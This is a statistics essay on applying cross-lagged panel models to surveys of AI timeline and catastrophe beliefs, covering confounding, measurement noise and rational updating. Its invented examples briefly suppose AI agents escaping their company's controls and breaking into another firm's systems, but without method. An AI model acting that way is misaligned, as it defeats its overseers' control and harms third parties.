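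News is the hardest case for the RI-CLPM because it may create a mood about AI that lasts from one wave to the next and affects both answers. When Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues (2026) simulated lasting influences of this kind in *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, the RI-CLPM gave false cross-lagged effects. If each piece of news instead moves both beliefs once and the two changes then fade separately, the residuals will correlate but the cross-lagged effects will be zero.

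A slowly changing mood that affects both beliefs can produce cross-lagged effects in the RI-CLPM even when neither belief affects the other. Suppose this mood accounts for half of the variance in each belief's departures from a person's usual level, and 80% of the mood carries over to the next wave. The other half of the variance is fresh noise. With three waves, the RI-CLPM would fit these data perfectly and give cross-lagged effects of 0.11 in both directions. It would also overestimate the variance of the intercepts, because they would include some of the slow mood.

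### Adding traits, questions and groups

Mulder and Hamaker described three additions to the basic model in a 2021 paper and provide code for them in *The RI-CLPM & Extensions*. All three would be useful for studying AI risk beliefs.

Researchers can test whether a shared disposition explains the correlation between the intercepts, which represent each person's usual level of each belief, by adding a trait they measured separately. A survey could ask once about distrust of technology companies, or about general pessimism, and the model could use the answers to predict both intercepts. If that trait is the shared disposition, the remaining correlation between the intercepts should be smaller. Only a very strong predictor could explain all of it. Suppose the intercepts correlate at 0.8 and distrust correlates at 0.7 with both. The remaining correlation would be (0.8 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or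 about 0.61. To bring it down to zero, distrust would have to correlate at about 0.9 with both intercepts.

Even that wouldn't settle which came first, since people may distrust technology companies because they fear AI. Measuring the trait before respondents had thought much about AI would help, but it is too late to do that with AI experts.

Researchers can also let the trait predict the answers at each wave separately. This makes sense if, for example, distrust matters more after an AI company has had a serious accident. If the trait's effect is the same at every wave, the model is equivalent to one where the trait predicts the intercepts. Researchers can also add a later outcome, such as whether respondents eventually support a pause in AI development, and test whether people's usual levels predict it or whether recent departures from those levels add anything.

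The second addition is to ask several questions about each belief. To measure beliefs about timing, a survey might ask for the year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving, the probability that it arrives by 2035, and agreement with a statement such as Field's "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". The model treats what the answers have in common as the belief, and the rest as error specific to each question.

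The basic RI-CLPM has no separate term for measurement error, so if someone wavers between 5% and 10% and happens to write 10%, the model counts the difference as a real departure from that person's usual level. If noise with a variance of 0.25 were added to everyone's answers in the second population, even an analyst who knew each person's usual level exactly would estimate the effect of timeline beliefs on catastrophe beliefs at 0.22 instead of 0.30.

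Usami describes an older model called STARTS that separates measurement error from departures with only one question per belief. It needs at least four waves, and may need around ten for stable estimates. Asking more questions at each wave is probably easier than keeping AI researchers in a panel for ten waves.

When several questions measure each belief, each question should relate to its belief in the same way throughout the panel. This may not hold in AI surveys, because respondents' idea of what counts as human-level AI can change as systems improve. An analyst can test for this by comparing a model that holds the relation constant with one that lets it vary. People can also have lasting habits on particular questions, such as always giving a low number for extinction and a much higher one for loss of control. A separate random intercept for each question can account for these habits.

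The third addition is to fit the model to several groups at once, such as AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) and the general public. The analyst first lets everything differ between groups, then requires the lagged effects to be equal and checks whether the fit becomes significantly worse. Experts might have settled views, with a high correlation between intercepts and small lagged effects, while the public might change both beliefs whenever AI is in the news. Pooling the groups would mix these two patterns. The comparison should use raw effects, because standardised effects can differ between groups just because one group's answers vary more.

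### Fitting the model

Analysts fit the RI-CLPM as a structural equation model, a set of regressions that can include unobserved variables, such as the intercepts. The software searches for the parameter values that make the variances and covariances implied by the model match those in the data as closely as possible. Mulder and Hamaker provide code for Mplus, a commercial program, and lavaan, a free package for the statistical language R.

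*A better cross-lagged panel model, from Hamaker et al. (2015)* gives a lavaan example with three waves of data on 405 children's antisocial behaviour and reading. Children who missed a wave stay in the analysis because the software uses whatever answers each child gave. This would be useful in an expert panel where some people drop out, although the estimates can still be wrong if they leave because of views they developed after their last answer.

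The RI-CLPM had one degree of freedom (21 − 20) and fitted acceptably (p = 0.07). The CLPM had four and fitted significantly worse (p = 0.0006). The usual test for this comparison is too cautious because the CLPM fixes the random-intercept variances at zero, the lowest value a variance can take. A significant result can therefore be trusted. For results that are not significant, Mulder and Hamaker's site has code for a corrected test.

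The intercepts accounted for about 45% of the variance in antisocial behaviour at the first wave and 63% of the variance in reading. The RI-CLPM fit better than the CLPM but estimated the effect of early reading on reading at the next wave much less precisely, with a standard error of 0.35 rather than 0.045. The RI-CLPM's acceptable fit is also weak evidence that the model is right, because it has only one degree of freedom.

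Analysts can get more precise estimates by requiring the lagged effects to be the same from wave to wave, which in a three-wave panel reduces the parameters from 20 to 16. This constraint only makes sense if the gaps between waves are about equal, since an effect over three months will usually differ from an effect over a year.

When a survey asks what year human-level AI will arrive, some respondents say never, which can't be recorded as a year. The probability that it arrives by a fixed date may therefore work better as a measure of timing. Answers on a five-point agreement scale, like those in Field's survey, only approximate the continuous measurements that the basic model assumes. The Mplus reading list includes a 2024 paper on cross-lagged models for yes-or-no and ranked answers.

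The software sometimes returns impossible estimates, most obviously a negative variance for an intercept or a residual, but also a correlation outside the range −1 to 1. If the estimated variances of the intercepts were 0.9 and 0.5 and their covariance 0.75, for example, the correlation would be 0.75 / √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 1.12. Statisticians call such results inadmissible or improper solutions. Software may print them with only a warning, so the analyst has to check for them.

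Large panels can also produce inadmissible estimates. Usami fitted the RI-CLPM to six waves of data on 4,671 American adolescents, relating their exposure to smoking in films to how much they smoked. The estimates were inadmissible when all the parameters could vary from wave to wave, so Usami had to hold the residual variances and covariances constant across waves. An AI panel might be especially prone to an estimated correlation above 1, because the true correlation between outlooks on timing and catastrophe could be so high that a little sampling error would push the estimate past 1.

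Besides holding parameters constant, analysts can collect more waves, ask several questions per belief or use Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with prior assumptions about plausible values. They can also limit the search to possible values, an option in Mulder's *powRICLPM*, a package for planning RI-CLPM studies. Setting a negative variance to zero brings back the CLPM's assumption that people have no usual level of that belief, even though the negative estimate may be due to chance in a small panel.

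Sorjonen and colleagues recommend checking RI-CLPM results with a different method, such as subtracting each person's own average from their answers. When they reanalysed data on self-esteem and problematic eating from 1,856 Dutch teenagers, they found positive, negative and null effects in the same data, and concluded that the effects in an earlier study may have been artefacts. But subtracting averages can also distort results in short panels. If people's answers varied around their stable levels only through noise, subtracting each person's three-wave average would make the results at any two waves correlate at −0.5, because an unusually high answer also raises the average subtracted from the other two.

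## When does a cross-lagged estimate mean that one belief changed another?

Suppose an RI-CLPM fits a panel well and gives a γ of 0.3 and a β near zero. People whose timelines shortened at one wave became more worried at the next, and the reverse didn't happen. Economists call this Granger causality, which means only that one thing helps to predict another. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, point out that such prediction implies causation only under further assumptions. For AI risk beliefs, a causal reading needs roughly these:

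- Nothing that changes between waves, such as news, moves both beliefs.
- A person's stable outlook affects their answers equally at every wave.
- One belief takes about as long to affect the other as the gap between waves.
- The answers record what people believe without much noise.
- A change in someone's timeline affects their worry in much the same way, whatever caused the change.

The effect of a change in someone's AI timeline may depend on what caused it. Rohrer and Murayama illustrate this with the question of whether obesity shortens life. A person can lose weight through diet, exercise or the amputation of a limb, and these will not affect life expectancy equally. Similarly, someone might expect AI sooner because a new model did well on a hard benchmark, or because a company's agents escaped its controls. The escape would probably worry them more. γ averages over whatever changed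 people's minds during the panel, so an estimate from a year of accidents may not hold in a year of steady progress.

### News that moves the two beliefs at different speeds

The RI-CLPM removes whatever stays constant in a person, and its wave averages remove any shift that everyone shares. Neither removes the effect of news that moves some people more than others. Mund, Johnson and Nestler (2021) warn that such changing influences can confound within-person models.

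In an invented example, a company announces in July that some of its AI agents broke into another company's systems, and investigators report in August that hundreds of agents took part.

Someone who reads the July announcement may shorten their timeline at once but become more worried about catastrophe only after the August report. A panel with waves in late July and September would show the shorter timeline first and the greater worry later, even if the person never inferred one from the other.

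Rohrer and Murayama give a similar example about talkativeness and happiness. A party makes people talkative that evening, but the pleasure of seeing old friends may build over several days. Talkativeness today would then predict happiness tomorrow, even after controlling for happiness today, because the party caused both.

The false effect can be large. Suppose fresh news arrives before every wave and moves some people more than others. Each person's reaction shows up in their timelines at that wave and in their catastrophe estimates one wave later. If these reactions account for half the variance of each belief's departures, and the rest is unrelated noise, the RI-CLPM would give a γ of 0.5 and a β of zero. If catastrophe estimates responded first and timelines one wave later, the two values would swap.

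More waves wouldn't help, because a population in which every one-point departure in timelines really did raise worry by half a point a wave later could still have exactly the same variances and covariances as the one in this example. *Identifying Unmeasured Confounders in Panel Causal Models* (Zheng, 2025) proposes a test for unmeasured influences on both variables and tries it on simulated RI-CLPM data. Tests of this kind work by finding where relaxing the model would improve its fit, so they could not detect the influence of news in this example, where the model already fits perfectly.

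Researchers can instead ask respondents how they reacted to the news. If a survey measured exactly how much each person reacted to the break-in, adding that measure to the regression would reduce the false γ to zero. Such a measure would be hard to get, since two people can take quite different things from the same article. If only half the variance in the measure reflected real reactions, the false γ would fall from 0.5 to 0.33.

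### Inferences that take minutes

If people infer danger from a new forecast within minutes, their answers about the forecast and the danger will change in the same wave. In *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects*, Muthén and Asparouhov (2024) examined models that allow for such same-wave effects and concluded that cross-lagged panel modeling can't be relied on for this purpose.

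They describe six models for three waves of data. One is the ordinary CLPM. The others let the two variables affect each other within a wave, in one direction or both, instead of lagged effects or alongside them. All six have the same number of parameters and fit the data equally well, so the data can't show which is right. Adding random intercepts doesn't change this.

For example, suppose an RI-CLPM gives a γ of 0.2 and a β of zero. Half of each departure carries over to the next wave, and the residuals, which each have a variance of 1, correlate at 0.4. At least three accounts fit these results perfectly:

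| | Delayed inference, plus news that moves both beliefs at once | Quick inference from timelines to catastrophe | Worry quickly brings dates forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines on catastrophe, one wave later | 0.2 | none | 0.2 |
| Catastrophe on timelines, one wave later | 0 | none | −0.2 |
| Timelines on catastrophe, same wave | none | 0.4 | none |
| Catastrophe on timelines, same wave | none | 0 | 0.4 |
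| Correlation left between residuals | 0.4 | 0 | none |

The 0.4 for quick inference is the lagged effect divided by the share of a timeline departure that carries over to the next wave (0.2 / 0.5). If worry responds immediately to a person's current timeline, and half of last wave's departure in timelines remains, last wave's timeline will predict today's worry even though the response didn't take six months.

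Each account assumes that certain effects or correlations are absent. A model with same-wave effects in both directions and no lagged effects assumes that last wave's timeline affects today's worry only through today's timeline. That assumption fails if someone spends months thinking through the implications of a new forecast. An analyst can include both same-wave and lagged effects, but must then assume that the residuals are uncorrelated, which means that no news moves both beliefs at once. With three waves, the analyst must also assume that the same-wave effects stay constant from wave to wave.

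For AI risk beliefs, the least plausible of these assumptions seems to be that there is no such news. If news alone produced the residual correlation of 0.4 and neither belief affected the other, a model that allowed only same-wave effects from timelines to catastrophe would still give an estimated effect of 0.4, followed by a partial reversal of −0.2 a wave later. An analyst might mistake this for people panicking and then calming down.

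Muthén and Asparouhov also describe a model that includes same-wave effects, lagged effects and correlated residuals. It works only if the same-wave and lagged effects stay constant while the share of each departure that carries over changes from wave to wave. Suppose 60% of a departure in timelines carries over from wave 1 to wave 2 but only 40% from wave 2 to wave 3, and the apparent γ falls from 0.34 to 0.26. Dividing the fall in γ by the fall in carry-over gives a same-wave effect of 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4, which leaves a direct lagged effect of 0.34 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.1. But if the carry-over fell only from 52% to 48%, γ would change by just 0.016, too little to distinguish from sampling error in any realistic panel of AI experts. The model performed well in simulations, but it failed in three of the five real datasets they tried and needed special care in the other two.

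Large samples help only somewhat. In simulations of the model without correlated residuals, with five waves of 500 people, the model detected a medium-sized same-wave effect in 56% or 79% of panels, depending on the method used to calculate uncertainty. With 1,000 people, the figures were 84% and 95%. Choosing the wrong direction for the effect can also produce misleading estimates. When the true same-wave effect ran only from self-esteem to depression (−0.43), a model that allowed only the opposite direction gave estimates between −0.39 and −0.67, with small standard errors and an equally good fit.

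In the five real datasets, every effect in the RI-CLPM also appeared in the model with both same-wave and lagged effects, though often as a same-wave effect. For instance, French students' grades seemed to affect their academic self-concept a term later in the RI-CLPM, but in the same term in the other model. That makes sense if students knew their grades when they answered the survey. But among 663 adults surveyed every two months, the RI-CLPM showed only a small effect of depression on later self-esteem. In the other model, that effect was about −0.1, and there was also a same-wave effect of self-esteem on depression of about −0.4.

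For explaining why AI risk beliefs go together, it matters little whether people infer danger from short timelines in a day or in six months, so mistaking a delayed effect for an immediate one would do little harm. It would be worse to conclude that people inferred one belief from the other when news had changed both. Models with same-wave effects make that mistake easier when they leave out correlated residuals. Speyer, Zhu and colleagues argue for including same-wave effects in *On the importance of considering concurrent effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel modelling*, using data on bullying and emotional problems. Muthén and Asparouhov recommend reporting the random-intercept model (RI-CLPM) alongside the alternatives, which seems better than picking one.

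### What noise does to the estimates

Noise in single answers can shrink the estimate of a real effect, as in the earlier example where γ fell from 0.30 to 0.22. It can also produce a nonzero estimate when there is no effect.

Suppose news moves both beliefs at the same wave, and neither belief affects the other. Departures in each belief have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.6 within a wave, and 80% of each departure carries over to the next wave. If people reported their beliefs exactly, the RI-CLPM would give cross-lagged effects of zero. If only the catastrophe answers contain noise, with a variance of 0.5, the model still fits perfectly with three waves, but it gives a γ of 0.38 and a β of zero. We would expect the same pattern if people inferred danger from short timelines.

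This happens because the catastrophe answer is a noisy measure of how worried someone was. Their timeline moved with the same news, so it carries extra information about their worry, which shows up in the regression as an effect of timelines. The RI-CLPM also has no term for noise that vanishes by the next wave. It estimates that 16% of a departure from someone's usual worry carries over, instead of 80%, and counts some of the lasting reaction to news as stable outlook.

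If the timeline answers were noisier, the false effect would run from catastrophe beliefs to timeline beliefs. The belief that is measured more accurately tends to look like the cause, and in AI surveys that is probably the timeline belief.

### What the random intercepts can hide

A person's random intercept measures the level around which their answers vary during the panel. Treating it as a measure of their disposition can mislead in two ways.

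An inference drawn long before the first wave, like Ada's, leaves the same intercepts as a shared disposition would. More generally, Rohrer and Murayama note that within-person data can miss a causal effect when the supposed cause hardly varies during the study, or when the effect takes longer to appear than the study lasts.

A panel may still show whether Ada's worry depends on her timeline now. If she worries because she expects AI in 2032, evidence that moves her date to 2045 should make her worry less. If her date moves that far and she worries just as much, she may have found other reasons to worry, or she may never have relied on her timeline. In either case, we still wouldn't know how she formed her view ten years ago.

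We can't learn how a change in dates affects other beliefs from people whose dates stay the same. If experienced researchers settled their views years ago, γ will mostly describe people who are still making up their minds. A γ of zero among experts would then be weak evidence that they don't connect the two beliefs.

The other problem is that a stable disposition can produce changes. Rohrer and Murayama say that stable traits can't explain within-person associations if their effects are constant throughout the study. A trait that affects how people interpret new evidence breaks that condition. For example, if Gus distrusts technology companies and Hana doesn't, they may interpret the agents' break-in differently when they both read about it between waves 1 and 2.

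| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 2035, 20% | 2031, 20% | 2031, 28% |
| Hana | 2045, 10% | 2044, 10% | 2044, 12% |

Gus and Hana both bring their dates forward at wave 2 and become more worried at wave 3. Gus moves his date by four years and his probability by 8 points, while Hana moves hers by one year and 2 points. Each person's probability rises by 2 points for every year their date moved. Subtracting the average shift doesn't remove this pattern, because Gus's date still moves 1.5 years more than average and his probability then rises 3 points more than average.

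In this constructed example, neither Gus nor Hana inferred anything about catastrophe from their timeline. Distrust made Gus react more strongly to the news on both questions, and he took longer to reconsider the risk than to reconsider the date. The result looks as if both people used the same rule to infer danger from timing.

Researchers who had measured distrust before the break-in could let it predict the answers at each wave separately, as in Mulder and Hamaker's extension of the RI-CLPM. If distrust explained the whole pattern, changes in people's dates would not predict later changes in their worry among people with the same level of distrust. But this test works only if the researchers asked about the right trait before the news arrived.

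### The dispute over within-person models

Methodologists disagree about whether researchers should use within-person models like the RI-CLPM. In *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, Hamaker (2023) reports a defence of the CLPM much like Orth and colleagues' argument about lasting differences, but thinks the dispute focuses too narrowly on how to model correlational data. Hamaker recommends that researchers state their questions more precisely, think about how quickly the process works, and consider other study designs.

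Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2022), as summarised by Usami, argued that the RI-CLPM controls for unmeasured stable causes only under quite limited conditions. The random intercept adds the same amount to each of a person's answers and does not affect that person's departures from their own average. A trait such as distrust might instead affect a belief at every wave, and each effect might carry over to later waves and to the other belief. Lüdtke and Robitzsch also objected that studying variation around a person's own average abandons the original causal question. They saw value in a CLPM that includes answers from more than one earlier wave.

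Extra waves help only a little in the invented panel with fixed outlooks, where the CLPM gave a false effect of 0.25 in each direction. If the analyst controls for both beliefs at the two previous waves, the false effect of the latest timeline on catastrophe falls to 0.11. But the timeline before that also gets a coefficient of 0.11, so the total is still 0.22. Adding earlier answers averages out the noise, but slowly. Usami similarly replies that the CLPM with extra waves still has no term for lasting differences between people, so it can capture only a limited range of them. Usami also agrees with Lüdtke and Robitzsch that part of the dispute is about which effect researchers want to estimate.

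*Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a reply to Lucas, argues that adjusting for measured confounders is often reasonable and that a blanket rule favouring random intercepts is premature.

How well this adjustment works depends on the measurements. If a survey in the same invented panel measured distrust of technology companies, and that distrust correlated at 0.7 with each outlook, adjusting for it would reduce the false effect from 0.25 to 0.17. Most of the false effect would remain, even though a covariate that good would be unusual. A survey could also ask about general pessimism, profession and reading habits, but nobody has shown that such questions capture most of what makes people's outlooks on AI differ.

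The RI-CLPM therefore seems the better starting point here, because the CLPM can make a disposition behind both beliefs look like people inferring one belief from the other. Lüdtke and Robitzsch's objection still matters, since the RI-CLPM worked in the fixed-outlook example only because the example satisfied the model's assumptions.

Rohrer and Murayama would put less weight on the distinction. Following people over time isn't necessary for causal inference, because a randomized experiment can estimate an average effect from a single round of answers. It isn't sufficient either, because influences that change over time can confound the results. But experiments on AI risk beliefs are prone to what they call "fat-handed" interventions, which affect several variables at once. A passage arguing that AI will arrive by 2030 would probably also make readers think that it is more powerful or harder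 to control. If their worry rose, we would not know whether the date was responsible.

### What other models would show

Several alternatives relax one or more of the RI-CLPM's assumptions. The models differ mainly in how they control for unmeasured stable causes, and Murayama and Gfrörer (2024) compare these approaches in *Thinking clearly about time-invariant confounders in cross-lagged panel models*.

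| Model | What it could show about AI risk beliefs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Trait-state model (STARTS) | Whether changes in worry last or are noise in one survey | Often gives impossible estimates |
| Dynamic panel model | Whether a stable outlook keeps pushing beliefs in one direction | Assumes a particular way for the push to build up |
| Latent change score model | Whether people with shorter timelines go on to become more worried | Estimates can depend on how the answers are scored |
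| Growth model with lagged residuals | Whether beliefs move together around each person's own trend | May remove the change of interest |

The STARTS model could in principle use four waves to recover the true γ of zero in the example where noisy catastrophe answers produced a false estimate of 0.38. The fourth wave matters because, leaving stable differences aside, the covariance between catastrophe answers at waves 1 and 4 would be 0.51, whereas the three-wave RI-CLPM estimates imply 0.58. That difference would be hard to detect in a small panel. STARTS can also allow the noise in the two answers to correlate, which would help if a bad mood on survey day makes people gloomier on both questions.

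The dynamic panel model, common in economics, puts the stable factor inside the lagged regression. Suppose distrust adds 4 points to someone's probability of catastrophe at every wave, and half of their previous level carries over. Distrust has then raised their answer by 4 points after one wave, 6 after two and 7 after three, approaching a limit of 8. The RI-CLPM instead assumes that distrust raises a person's answer by the same amount at every wave.

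This difference disappears once the push has levelled off. Usami explains that the dynamic panel model and the RI-CLPM are equivalent when the lagged effects are constant and the model accounts for the process having started before the first wave. The two may therefore give similar estimates for researchers who have thought about AI risk for a decade, but the dynamic panel model may be more realistic for members of the public who started thinking about it last year. The simulations in *How to Deal With Reverse Causality Using Panel Data* favour a closely related cross-lagged model with fixed effects when either variable might affect the other.

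The latent change score model also has a stable factor that builds up, and a term for measurement error. Analysts often write it in terms of the change between waves, so it would suit the question of whether people who expect AI soon later become more worried. But unless its lagged effects are constant, adding a fixed number to everyone's answers changes the results. For example, recording a forecast as 2035 could give a different γ from recording it as 35 years after 2000.

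Growth models with lagged residuals first remove each person's trend. This would be useful if some people were steadily becoming more worried for reasons unrelated to their timelines. But if the date in someone's timeline moves a year closer at every wave and their worry rises by 3 points each time, removing the trends also removes the whole relationship. Usami criticizes the approach for this reason.

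Epidemiologists often use marginal structural models instead. These weight respondents so that people whose timelines shortened resemble people whose timelines didn't in everything measured beforehand. *Causal Effects of Time-Varying Exposures* (2024) compares these models with structural equation models such as the RI-CLPM, which critics say assume too much about the form of the relationships between variables. The weights can adjust for news exposure that changes between waves, but only if the survey measured it.

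Usami suggests choosing a main model based on how the researcher thinks the data arose, then fitting the others as checks. In the data on smoking in films and adolescents' own smoking, when cross-lagged effects could vary between waves, some were significant in the RI-CLPM or the dynamic panel model but not in both. For AI risk beliefs, a positive γ in the RI-CLPM, the dynamic panel model and STARTS would make stable outlooks and noisy answers less likely explanations. But news that shortened people's timelines first and raised their worry later would also produce a positive γ in all three, even if the change in timelines didn't cause the worry.

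## What pattern should probability forecasts show if people update on evidence well?

If respondents answered in probabilities and reasoned perfectly, γ would be zero. Their forecasts would already reflect everything they believed, so none of those beliefs could predict which way the forecasts would move next.

If people update on evidence well, the probability they give now should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give later. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019 working paper, published in a journal in 2021). Before the first toss, an observer gives two heads a probability of 25%. After it, she will say 50% if the coin landed heads and 0% if it landed tails, which averages 25%. If she expected to say 35% on average, she should say 35% before the toss.

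A sequence whose expected next value is its present value is a martingale. The probabilities of a Bayesian, someone who revises them by the rules of probability as evidence arrives, always form one. Before any piece of news, a Bayesian's probability of catastrophe is an average over what the news might be:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(news) × P(catastrophe given that news)

The left side is her present forecast and the right side is her expected next one. So the expected value of Zₜ(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) is zero, where Y is her probability of catastrophe and Z is anything she knows at wave t, such as her previous forecast, her latest change of mind or her timeline. In the cross-lagged equation for catastrophe, δ would therefore be 1 and γ 0. If she also gives her timeline as a probability, such as the chance of human-level AI by 2035, then α would be 1 and β 0.

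### A change of mind within one wave

Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.30 if AI arrives soon and 0.02 if it doesn't. If she gives early arrival a probability of 0.4, her overall probability of catastrophe should be 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.132. If news raises her probability of early arrival to 0.6, her overall probability of catastrophe should rise immediately to 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.188.

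The table compares her with a slow reasoner, who closes only half of the remaining gap at each wave, and an overreactor, who moves twice as far as the news warrants and then corrects.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival (all three people) | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Catastrophe, consistent reasoner | 0.132 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
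| Catastrophe, slow reasoner | 0.132 | 0.160 | 0.174 | 0.181 |
| Catastrophe, overreactor | 0.132 | 0.244 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

The consistent reasoner inferred danger from timing, but her answers show no delayed change. In a cross-lagged model, her inference would appear only as a correlation between the two residuals at wave 2. To find the direction of the inference, an analyst would need the same-wave models that Muthén and Asparouhov compared.

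In a panel of slow reasoners, γ would be 0.14 and δ would be 0.5. Each 10-point rise in the probability of early arrival would raise the probability of catastrophe by 1.4 points a wave later, given the previous catastrophe answer. In a panel of overreactors, γ would also be positive, at 0.28, but δ would be zero because their next answer depends only on what their timeline implies. A positive γ therefore doesn't show whether people respond too little or too much at first. Successive changes in the catastrophe answer do show this, because slow reasoners keep moving in the same direction while overreactors reverse.

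News may also change the 0.30. If researchers find a better way to control AI systems just as early arrival becomes more likely, she might lower that figure to 0.20. Her probability of catastrophe would then be 0.128, slightly below where it started. Her timeline still affects her worry, but an analyst who looked only at her two answers would see almost no connection between them.

### Beliefs with no usual level

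The RI-CLPM doesn't fit this account of good reasoning. It assumes that people tend to return to their own usual level of worry, so someone who is more worried than usual should expect her worry to fade. But a good forecaster who expected to become less worried would lower her estimate of the risk right away.

The simplest martingale is a random walk, in which each wave adds a step that is independent of the past. Suppose timeline beliefs have a variance of 1.5 at wave 1 and each step has a variance of 0.25. Then wave 1 beliefs have a covariance of 1.5 with beliefs at every later wave. The variance of beliefs rises to 1.75 at wave 2 and 2 at wave 3.

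The RI-CLPM can reproduce these numbers only if departures carry over in full (α = 1). The intercept variance and the variance of the departures at wave 1 then enter every formula only as a sum. Intercept and first-wave variances of 1 and 0.5, 0 and 1.5, or 1.4 and 0.1 therefore all fit perfectly. This is the exception in Cao's proof that three waves are enough. If people keep every change of mind, we can't tell from any number of waves how much of their initial disagreement came from a lasting outlook.

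Noise in the answers makes the solution unique but misleading. Suppose both beliefs follow random walks, the steps correlate at 0.6 because people infer one belief from the other within a wave, and every answer includes noise with a variance of 0.5. With three waves, the RI-CLPM fits these data perfectly. It treats everything people believed at wave 1 as a stable outlook, because those beliefs carry over in full to later waves and the noise does not. Although everyone in this example updates perfectly, the model also gives cross-lagged effects of 0.14 in both directions between waves 2 and 3, compared with zero between waves 1 and 2.

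*A Cautionary Note on Avoiding the Initial Conditions Problem in the CLPM-RI* reports simulations in which common ways of handling the first wave often biased the estimated autoregressive and cross-lagged effects.

An analyst with probability forecasts could first check whether changes between waves are unrelated to earlier answers. If they are unrelated, the RI-CLPM's division of answers into stable levels and departures from them probably doesn't describe these people. Noise also complicates this check, because an unusually high answer tends to be followed by a lower one.

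### What real forecasters do

Economists have long tested whether forecasts behave this way. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) checked whether revisions to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices correlated with earlier revisions. Efficient forecasts would show no correlation, but the correlation was positive in 50 of 51 tests. Forecasters who had just raised an estimate tended to raise it again, like the slow reasoner above.

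In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf studied about 1,200 adjustments made between 1978 and 1982 by four major forecasters and the consensus. They concluded that forecasters process information slowly and dislike large, rapid changes. *Economic Forecasts*, which covers growth forecasts for 14 major economies from 1990 onwards, similarly found that revisions were extremely smooth and that forecasters did not predict a recession until fairly late in the year it happened.

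A panel's average forecast can make its members look slower to update than they are. If half of the panel reads an important report before wave 2 and the other half before wave 3, the average moves twice in the same direction, although each person updated fully in a single step. Clements (2021), in *Do Survey Joiners and Leavers Differ from Regular Participants?*, discusses theories in which some people pay more attention to new data than others.

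Reading the news late wouldn't by itself produce a cross-lagged effect, because both of a person's answers would change when she read it. The effect would appear if she kept her timeline forecast up to date but at first repeated her old answer on catastrophe. That seems plausible for AI researchers, who see evidence about progress every week and may rarely reconsider the risk.

Tests like these need repeated forecasts of the same event. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968, has averaged about 40 panelists a quarter since 1990 and gives each an identifier. It collected eight successive forecasts of 2016 inflation, from early 2015 to late 2016 (Clements, Rich and Tracy 2022, *Surveys of Professionals*). An AI survey could do the same by always asking about arrival by 2035. If each wave asked about "the next ten years" instead, the period would shift, and answers could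 change even if nobody had learned anything.

Augenblick and Rabin developed a different test, based on how much people's beliefs move. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a person's probability. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current probability, so it is highest at 50%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the coin example, uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16 and ends at zero. If the first toss is heads, the belief goes from 25% to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, a movement of 5/16. If it is tails, the belief drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the fall in uncertainty.

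People who keep changing their minds without becoming more certain show excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin studied 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. When they left out the final step to the known outcome, the excess was 32%. The second figure is more relevant to a panel on AI catastrophe because no respondent will learn the outcome between waves.

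Excess movement also seems to be a personal trait. Forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second, with a correlation of 0.23, or 0.71 among those who made more than the average number of forecasts. So a lasting trait could affect how readily people change their minds about AI, as well as which views they hold. Measurement error would explain the excess only if answers near 50% had a random error with a standard deviation of about 13 points, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausibly high.

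Ordinary people's forecasts may be much less steady. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied the test to a nationally representative survey about wages and found that movement was 5.18 times the fall in uncertainty. Its simulations suggest measurement error alone is unlikely to explain this.

The excess movement test needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when total movement is at least 3. A change from 0.132 to 0.188 adds about 0.003 to that total, so a panel would need nearly 1,000 changes of that size to reach 3.

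The evidence that economists revise too slowly seems to conflict with the evidence that volunteers move too much. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a possible explanation. In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. If this holds for AI, respondents might overreact to a minor benchmark result and underreact to a serious accident. Correcting either mistake could produce a positive γ.

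### One shared history

A cross-lagged effect in a panel on AI risk could differ from zero even if nobody has made a mistake. A Bayesian's changes in belief average out to zero over all the ways events might go, but everyone in a panel lives through the same events. A panel on AI catastrophe has only one event to average over, while Augenblick and Rabin had 291 and allowed for news about one event moving many forecasters together.

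Suppose every respondent reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if AI is coming soon as if it is not. Someone who gave AI coming soon a 50% probability should move to 75%, and someone who gave it 80% should move to 92%. If both put the probability of catastrophe at 0.30 if AI comes soon and 0.02 if it does not, their overall probabilities of catastrophe rise by 7 points and 3.4 points. Their earlier answers predict the size of the change, although both people updated correctly. A report pointing the other way would have produced a different pattern, but only one of the two reports appeared.

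The equality also requires the right initial probability. Someone whose initial probability is too low will tend to raise it as evidence arrives, even if she updates correctly on each piece. Panel members who disagree about when AI will arrive can't all have the right initial probability, so some of them will probably show a trend.

### Carlsmith on becoming predictably more worried

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) applied the martingale argument to a pattern he had noticed in others and in himself. People who weren't very worried about AI became much more worried when an impressive new system came out, even if they had expected AI to improve. If they expected the improvement, they should have been more worried before the system came out.

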